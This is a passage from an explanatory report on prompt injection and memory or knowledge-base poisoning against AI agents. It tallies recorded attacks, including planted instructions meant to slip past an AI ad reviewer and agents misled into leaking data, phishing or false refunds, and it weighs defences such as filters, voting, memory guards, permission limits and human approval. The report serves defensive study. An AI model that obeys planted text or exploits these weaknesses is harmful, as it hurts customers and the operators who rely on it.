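| What it can do | Answer the customer | Answer from the shop's documents | Also search the web, save records and send email in the shop's name |
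| What an outsider's planted text could achieve | Nothing, unless a customer pastes it in | False answers to everyone who asks about one subject | Customers' data sent to a stranger, phishing emails to customers, and a repeat of either in later sessions |

The model's weights are identical in all three deployments, so a safety test in plain chat would give them all the same score. The knowledge base adds text from a few suppliers whom the shop knows and can hold responsible. The third deployment adds text from an unlimited number of strangers and gives the agent more ways to do harm. Text from any of the five kinds of outside writer (suppliers, website owners, commenters, emailers and other customers) could lead to any of three actions, so the shop has 15 routes to consider, and one more tool would add five.

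Chu writes that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot enlarges its attack surface. That may be true, but the increase can be very small, as it is with the curated knowledge base. A larger attack surface also does not always mean more harm overall. Without documents, the shop's chatbot would have to guess the returns policy, and its mistakes might harm customers more than a rare forged document would. Good documents on a subject also make it harder for a planted one to rank among the top results. The shop could reasonably decide that the curated knowledge base makes its chatbot safer, even though it adds an entry point.

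### How much exploitation is on record

An attack surface is a system's exposure to attack, so it can grow even if no attacks occur. A lack of attacks would still matter to a company deciding how much to spend on protection.

Khodayari and colleagues made the most thorough count of planted instructions on the public web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of such instructions. They then removed harmless matches, such as tutorials about prompt injection, partly by hand. This left 9,676 pages with planted instructions, or about one in 124,000. Adding results from two services that scan internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 instructions.

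Few of these looked like serious crime. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Thousands were defensive. They told AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, or were meant to expose bots. About 1,500 promoted a product, a website or a job candidate. There were 157 meant to make an agent run commands, some of them destructive, and only 13 meant to obtain confidential data.

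Google scanned several editions of the same archive and also found mostly pranks, search promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few attempts at data theft were unsophisticated, and Google saw no sign that attackers had adopted researchers' advanced methods at scale. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so the rise could be only a few pages.

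Check Point Research (2026) observed a steeper increase in its own monitoring, where detections of longer malicious texts rose about fivefold from March to May 2026, to nearly 1% of prompts. It treats length as a sign that a text came from a document or an agent's tools, so these detections are only indirect evidence of planted text. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported its first real case of planted text meant to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

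Actual losses are harder to find. The clearest case is still GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking group that injected instructions into an AI vendor's testing environment and obtained its credentials. Much of the other evidence is attempts or demonstrations. The four attacks that Constantin covers, all from about ten days in July 2026, were the work of researchers. Chu's survey opens with three "production incidents", but the first is an undated scenario about what a malicious document "can" do. Secondary reports can also overstate the number of real attempts. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, mentions over 50 companies, but Microsoft counted 50 attempts by 31 companies.

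For comparison, Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the most common ways into the networks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated in 2025 were software exploits (32% of cases where the entry point was identified) and voice phishing (11%). Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on data from more than 625,000 customers, concludes that AI mostly speeds up familiar attacks and that evidence of entirely new types is limited, but it lists coding agents that fetch compromised software on their own among its most immediate concerns.

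The public record probably understates the problem. Both web surveys searched for text that looks like an instruction, so they would have missed a forged returns policy or an invented past case. Neither could cover private mailboxes, company knowledge bases or agents' memories, and both could have missed malicious websites that show their planted text only to AI agents. Victims may also never learn why their agent gave a bad answer. As of late 2026, it is well established that agents are exposed to these attacks, and attempts are common enough to find, but proven thefts by this route are rare.

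### Why operators are different

The five premises describe what an outsider can do to someone else's agent. A criminal operating their own agent needs no entry point into it, so filling its context with expert knowledge makes the agent more capable without widening anyone's attack surface.

In May 2026, Sophos discovered an attacker running about a dozen AI agents from a device inside a customer's network. The agents read research articles from a security company's blog, extracted attack techniques and tested malware against several security products. They produced nearly 80 software modules and did weeks of work in days. The same operator later stole data and deployed ransomware. Sophos notes that such attackers still have to get into a network, move through it and take data out through channels that defenders can observe. The articles helped the operator exploit weaknesses faster, but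 the victims already had those weaknesses. The operator's agents may also be vulnerable to planted text, since they read files and pages that their targets control.

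## Which defences help and what they cost

Before planted text can do harm, it has to enter a store, come up in a search, influence the model and lead to an action. An operator can intervene at any of these steps, but most measures also block some legitimate text or slow the agent down. *PRA-RAG* (2026) requires a defence to keep accuracy above a set minimum while it lowers attack success, because a system could otherwise reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing every request.

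### Before text enters the store

The simplest defence is to let fewer people write to the agent's data store. If a shop stops importing posts from its customer forum, a forged returns policy posted there never reaches its agent, however convincing it is. But the agent loses the posts in which customers explain how to fix a kettle. Giving each customer a separate memory protects customers from one another, but the agent learns from fewer cases.

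An operator who has to accept outside text can at least record where it came from. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches a signed trust label to each memory record, so software can detect later changes to the label. It also links each record the agent writes to the records the agent drew on. Suppose the agent summarises a stranger's email and saves the summary. The summary reads like anything else the agent writes, so a filter that checks only the wording would miss it. The links let software treat the summary as no more trustworthy than the email. If the operator later learns that the email was malicious, they can also use the links to find everything the agent derived from it.

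A label records the source of a statement but not whether it is true. If a criminal takes over a supplier's email account, false bank details will arrive with a high-trust label, while an honest new customer's messages will start with a low-trust one. The technique is also new. In April 2026, a month before *MemLineage*, Chu listed cryptographic proof of where memories come from as an open challenge.

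Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes a free tool from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The tool applies written rules to an agent's memory and computes a digital fingerprint of values that should never change. Any later change to those values produces a different fingerprint, so this check reliably catches tampering, but it can't detect a record that was already false when the agent saved it. The project calls its current rules "a first layer" and has yet to test them against attackers who know them.

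### Filtering what the search returns

A filter can still discard suspicious passages after the search and before the model reads them. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that looks for groups of similar passages, because texts planted for the same question tend to resemble one another. It fetches ten passages instead of five and groups those with similar vectors. It then scores each group of three or more by its size, how tightly packed it is and how close it is to the query, and removes the highest-scoring group.

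With five planted texts per question, the average attack success rate was between 0.8% and 16.2%, depending on the attack and the question set. The filter removed between 0% and 10% of the genuine passages. It is weak when the search returns only a few planted texts, because they may not form a group.

*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) found the opposite weakness in detectors that use retrieval scores. With one planted passage in the context, a detector caught 59 of the 60 replies that contained the attacker's answer, but with five it caught none. An operator may therefore want both kinds of filter, but would then have to accept the mistakes of both.

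Few studies document those mistakes well. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and found that 12 did not report the false-positive rate (the share of genuine documents wrongly flagged) at the setting the defence would use in practice. A typical filter gives each document a suspicion score and discards those above a chosen cut-off. Even if it ranks planted documents above genuine ones very well, it can fail because the cut-off is in the wrong place. In one test, a scorer that Kumar and Sahaym built had an AUROC of 0.953, where 1 means a perfect ranking, but missed 98.6% of the planted documents at its preset cut-off.

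They also found that existing filters wrongly remove genuine documents. The first stage of TrustRAG removed 24% of them, and a filter that looks for contradictions between documents removed 42%. At a rate of 24%, an agent that retrieves five genuine passages per query loses more than one of them on average, even if nobody ever attacks the shop.

Filters can also be slow. *TRIS* (2026), which applies several filters in turn, reduced attack success on three question sets from 67%, 87% and 64% to 3%, 14% and 4%, respectively. But its consistency check added 16 to 19 seconds per query. That delay could be acceptable for an agent that works overnight, but a customer waiting in a chat would probably leave.

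The way researchers count successful attacks can hide how well a filter works. Many studies count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the reply, even if the reply rejects that answer. Dahal and Xiong tested TrustRAG this way on 100 questions, with one planted passage each. The count was 60 both with and without the defence, because TrustRAG apparently prevented 20 successes and introduced 20 new ones.

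They read those 40 cases and found that 16 of the prevented successes were genuine, but only six of the new ones were. In the other 14 new cases, the defended model mentioned the false answer but questioned or rejected the evidence for it. An AI judge that counted only replies endorsing the attacker's answer found 35 successes without TrustRAG and 11 with it. The defence therefore worked much better than it first appeared to, though it made the model accept a false answer in six cases where the undefended model hadn't.

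### Answering from each passage separately

A system can also keep every passage and limit how much influence each one has. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence called RobustRAG. The model answers the question once for each passage, seeing only that passage, and the software combines the answers. When the possible answers are few and fixed, the software can take a majority vote.

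Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return a kettle. The shop's genuine passages all give the correct limit of 30 days, and forged ones give a year. The search returns five passages, so each forged one among them takes the place of a genuine one.

| Forged passages | Votes for 30 days | Votes for a year | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 30 days |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 30 days |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 30 days |
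| 3 | 2 | 3 | A year |

An ordinary RAG system gives the model all the retrieved passages together, so one persuasive forgery can outweigh four genuine passages. If the model instead answers from each passage separately and the most common answer wins, a forgery counts as only one vote, however persuasive it is. The correct answer is certain to win if its lead among the genuine passages is larger than the number of planted ones.

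The example is optimistic, because real passages often don't answer the question. If only two genuine passages mention a time limit, their lead of two is enough against one forgery, but two forgeries could produce a tie. Zhang and colleagues found fewer than three relevant passages in the top five for most of the questions they checked, so the lead will often be this small. Retrieving more passages helps if the extra ones are relevant.

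Free-text answers are harder to count because different wordings, such as "30 days" and "within a month", can mean roughly the same thing. One version of RobustRAG counts keywords across the separate answers and has the model write a final answer from the most common keywords. Another combines the model's predictions for each next word. In tests on short-answer questions with one planted passage among ten, attacks succeeded on 37% to 97% of questions without the defence and 3% to 15% with it.

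RobustRAG also guaranteed correct answers to 71% of multiple-choice questions whatever the one planted passage contained, even if the attacker knew everything about the system. This is valuable because defences tested only against fixed attacks often do worse against attackers who adapt to them. For short free-text answers, the guarantee covered only 26% to 38% of questions, and it disappeared once half the passages were planted.

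The defence lowered accuracy on short answers by at most seven percentage points when there was no attack. The loss was larger for written biographies, where an AI judge's score for one model fell from 78 out of 100 to between 63 and 71. Because the model sees one passage at a time, it also can't easily answer a question that needs facts from two passages. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage could answer.

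RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system. *RAGuard* (2026), which also checks passages separately, runs the model six times to answer from five passages. The time taken can increase by less than the number of runs, since the model reads much less text in each run.

### Inside the model

Developers can train a model on documents that contain instructions, so that it learns to treat instructions in retrieved text as part of the material instead of as orders. Similar training seems to have helped against many-shot attacks. It may also explain why GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the fewest planted instructions in the tests by Xu, Wang and colleagues, although the models differ in many other ways.

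Such training is a drawback when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as an installation guide. It also does little to protect against false facts, since the shop's agent still has to rely on the returns policy.

Adding a warning to the prompt takes fewer resources than training but can backfire. When Dahal and Xiong told a model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, the share of its replies that endorsed the attacker's answer rose from 35% to 61% on one question set and from 42% to 55% on another. Warnings had worked well against the many-shot attack on Claude 2.0, so a warning that helps against one attack may not help against another.

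Another defence changes how the model processes retrieved text. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) uses sparse attention, in which each token can draw on only some of the others. It reports higher accuracy and lower attack success than its baseline. Changing the attention mechanism requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model don't have.

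The same is true of detectors that monitor a model's internal activity. In *RevPRAG*, the best-known early example, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) recorded the activity at the last token of the prompt, across all layers, just before the model wrote an answer. They then trained a small network to tell from this activity whether the model went on to give the correct answer or the attacker's. The network caught about 98% of the attacker's answers and wrongly flagged about 1% of the correct ones. The five models were small even for 2024, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

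RevPRAG doesn't change the retrieved passages, so the model loses no useful evidence. But its training compared correct answers with planted ones, and a deployed system also gives wrong answers that nobody planted. It may not work for agents either, because tests by Pan, Yang and colleagues found that tool descriptions made the difference between harmful and harmless requests less clear inside the model. They studied refusals rather than planted facts, but a detector developed on plain questions, like RevPRAG, could have the same problem.

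### Checking and repairing memory

Filters designed for prompt injection often miss planted memories, so researchers have built defences specifically for memory. In *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the agent retrieves several memories and reasons separately about what each one implies for the current task. If memories of three past refunds imply that the agent should check the order and a fourth implies that it needn't, the software goes with the majority and discards the fourth. It also saves the faulty reasoning as a "lesson", and the agent revises any later plan that resembles a saved lesson.

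A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95%, according to the paper's abstract. This fits the retrieval stage of the hospital-records test, where success fell from 100% to about 2%. In the same test, the share of attacks that achieved their final goal fell less, from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and the retriever. The benefit was smaller on a question-answering agent, where final success fell from 36% to 23% in one set-up and from 48% to 43% in another.

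Accuracy on ordinary hospital tasks fell from 83.0% to 71.3% in the worst case and rose slightly in another. The share of attacks that reached their final goal fell from 42% with two retrieved memories to 4% with eight.

Comparing memories with each other can't help when the agent retrieves only one, as *MemForm* (2026) notes. It also fails when most of the records are planted, according to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), because the genuine record then looks wrong. Even without an attacker, the comparison may flag a correct record, because the right way to handle a rare case may differ from everything else in memory.

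In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tried to stop email and calendar assistants from saving bad records. They tested five memory systems and four models. Without a defence, the assistants saved about 98% of the planted texts and acted on about 60%.

One defence has a language model judge each piece of text before the agent saves it to memory. Under the mildest policy, the model judges only whether the text might be useful, and this let most planted texts through on three of the four models. Under the strictest policy, the model scores the text on seven points, including its source, whether it could change the agent's behaviour and whether it contradicts existing memories. Ordinary code then rejects low-scoring texts, and a second model checks the rest for signs that they manipulated the first judge.

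With this policy, the assistants saved an average of 15% of the planted texts on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash. On the small Llama 3.1 8B, they saved 77%, so the defence depends on a capable judge. Adding a screen that checks memories again when the assistant retrieves them reduced overall attack success to below 12% on the three stronger models and to 20% on Llama.

The defence reduced usefulness only slightly. In the main test, the F1 score, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely an answer matches a reference answer, fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on the models that the stricter settings affected. However, the tasks came from an invented five-day working week, and the attackers didn't know about the defence. A real assistant would also need several extra model calls whenever it saved or retrieved something.

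If bad records get in anyway, the operator has to find them. Chu points out that an attack through memory can look like a normal save in one session and a normal retrieval in another, so an investigator has to compare records across sessions. Deleting everything suspicious could also destroy good records. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, propose lowering the influence of suspect records step by step instead. In their system, DREAM, each record has a weight between 0 and 1, and

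retrieval score = weight × cosine similarity to the query

When a record looks suspicious, DREAM multiplies its weight by e^(−λ) in each round, where λ (lambda) sets the speed of forgetting. For example, a planted record might have a similarity of 0.9 and a genuine one 0.7, both with a weight of 1. If λ is 0.4, the planted record's weight falls to 0.67 after one round and its score to 0.60, so the genuine record ranks higher. The weights of stable, useful records can recover, so wrongly suspecting a record does less harm than deleting it.

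Liu and colleagues compared DREAM with their own run of A-MemGuard on a hospital-records agent, using the AgentPoison attack.

| Defence | GPT-5.4-mini: attack success | GPT-5.4-mini: accuracy | Claude Haiku 4.5: attack success | Claude Haiku 4.5: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 70.8% | 62.5% | 45.8% |
| A-MemGuard | 65.2% | 73.9% | 11.8% | 71.1% |
| DREAM | 2.1% | 85.0% | 3.7% | 75.0% |

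DREAM did best on both measures and used 38% fewer tokens than A-MemGuard. The 65.2% is far above the 6% to 36% that Wei and colleagues reported for their own system. The models and set-ups differed, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than a rival's, so neither figure should be taken as typical. With DREAM, a question-answering agent's accuracy ranged from 32% to 61% depending on the settings, so poor tuning could make the agent much less useful.

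It is also unclear why DREAM's method of identifying suspicious records works. It adds a little random noise to each record's vector and combines three measures of how the vector changes. Two of them depend only on the angle between the vector and its noisy copy. For vectors of equal length, random noise changes this angle by the same amount on average, whatever the record contains. The method may be detecting differences in length, or it may rely mostly on the third measure. Until someone explains this, it is hard to predict how well DREAM would handle other attacks.

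### Limiting what the agent can do

All the defences discussed so far try to stop the agent from being misled. Limits on the agent's actions reduce the damage when those defences fail, because software outside the model enforces the limits. The permission checks that Cartagena and Teixeira tested are one example.

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its job requires. The shop's agent might be allowed to refund up to £50, and only to the card that paid for the order. A forged policy could still make the agent issue a refund that nobody is owed, but couldn't make it send £5,000 to a stranger. These limits are less convenient for the shop, because someone has to handle larger refunds and customers whose cards have expired. The limits also have to cover ways of sending out data that don't look like tools, such as the display of answers, which EchoLeak exploited.

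Operators can also separate untrusted data from decisions about tools. In one such design, a model uses only the user's request to decide which tools to call. A second model, which has no tools, then reads the documents and returns only the requested values, such as a date or an amount. Text planted in a document therefore can't add a tool call, such as one that sends an email, although it can still make a returned value wrong.

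Fixing the agent's plan in advance would have stopped many of the attacks in which an assistant sent phishing links to a whole contact list. It would not stop the attack that altered bank details, because the agent already planned to pay the invoice and the attack changed only the account it paid. It also makes the agent less flexible. A programming agent often can't know what to do next until it has read an error message, so a fixed plan would prevent much of its useful work.

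For actions with serious consequences, the operator can require a person's approval. In the earlier example of the forged returns policy, the outsider had roughly a 35% chance of at least one success in 20 refund requests, partly because the payment system paid half the time without a person's approval. An approval step would not change how often the forged policy misled the model, but it could stop some of the resulting payments. If it cut the payment rate from 50% to 5%, each request would succeed with probability 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.006 once the forged policy was in the store. The chance of at least one success in 20 requests would be 1 − 0.994^20, or about 11%, which falls to about 6% after multiplying by the 0.5 chance that the policy enters the store.

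Human approval works only if the approver looks at the details that would reveal a problem. An employee asked to approve "pay invoice 4417" will probably click yes, but may call the supplier if the request also shows that the account number changed yesterday. Someone who has to approve 200 harmless actions a day will soon stop reading them, so it makes sense to require approval only for actions that could cause large losses or are hard to undo.

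### When the operator is the criminal

None of these defences stops criminals who equip their own agents. They choose what goes into the store and want the agent to use it, so they have no reason to install a filter or a spending limit. Apart from the model's refusals, the main defence is the company that hosts the model.

The host is well placed to detect misuse because a model retains nothing between calls, so the operator has to keep sending the host the instruction file, retrieved passages and relevant memories. A file that criminals reuse almost word for word, as some influence campaigns did, can help the host link sessions and accounts that otherwise seem unrelated. The host can also look at what the agent does over time.

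A host can close an account once it is confident that the account is being used maliciously. Anthropic does this regularly, but a ban does little to stop a criminal who can open another account or, like GTG-50020, use stolen keys. The criminal also still has the files and knowledge base on their own computer, and these may work with another company's model. Sharing threat reports helps other hosts look for the same files and methods, and helps potential victims prepare. Companies have to leave out some details, because publishing too much would teach other criminals.

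Monitoring burdens honest customers too. The host has to examine their private work, and people who test their own company's security ask for much the same help as attackers do. A verification programme lets known defenders continue, but it adds delay and paperwork, and it may exclude independent researchers who have no employer to vouch for them.

A criminal who runs a downloaded model on private computers avoids all of these measures. The developer can't monitor the agent, close its account or reliably withdraw the model. The targets then have to protect themselves. They can fix known flaws and watch their networks, whether the attacker is a person or an agent.

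### Blocking bad lessons without losing good ones

Operators give agents memory to change the agents' behaviour, and attackers rely on the same effect. Chu describes a "fundamental tension" between rich memory, which makes agents useful, and clean memory, which makes them secure.

The conflict is sharpest for new information. An agent learns most from records that differ from what it already knows, such as when a supplier changes bank, the shop shortens its returns period or an employee finds a better way to handle a complaint. Each of these contradicts older records, and the memory policy of Torres and colleagues counts such contradictions against a text. News of the bank change may also come from only one source. A-MemGuard could likewise discard the employee's better method because it differs from the old ones.

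An operator can reduce the conflict by requiring more evidence for riskier lessons. The shop's agent could learn freely about the tone of its replies, where a bad lesson does little harm, but need confirmation from a second source before it learns anything about payments. Someone has to decide in advance which lessons are dangerous, and they might leave out one that looks trivial, such as an invented record that teaches the agent to skip one routine check.
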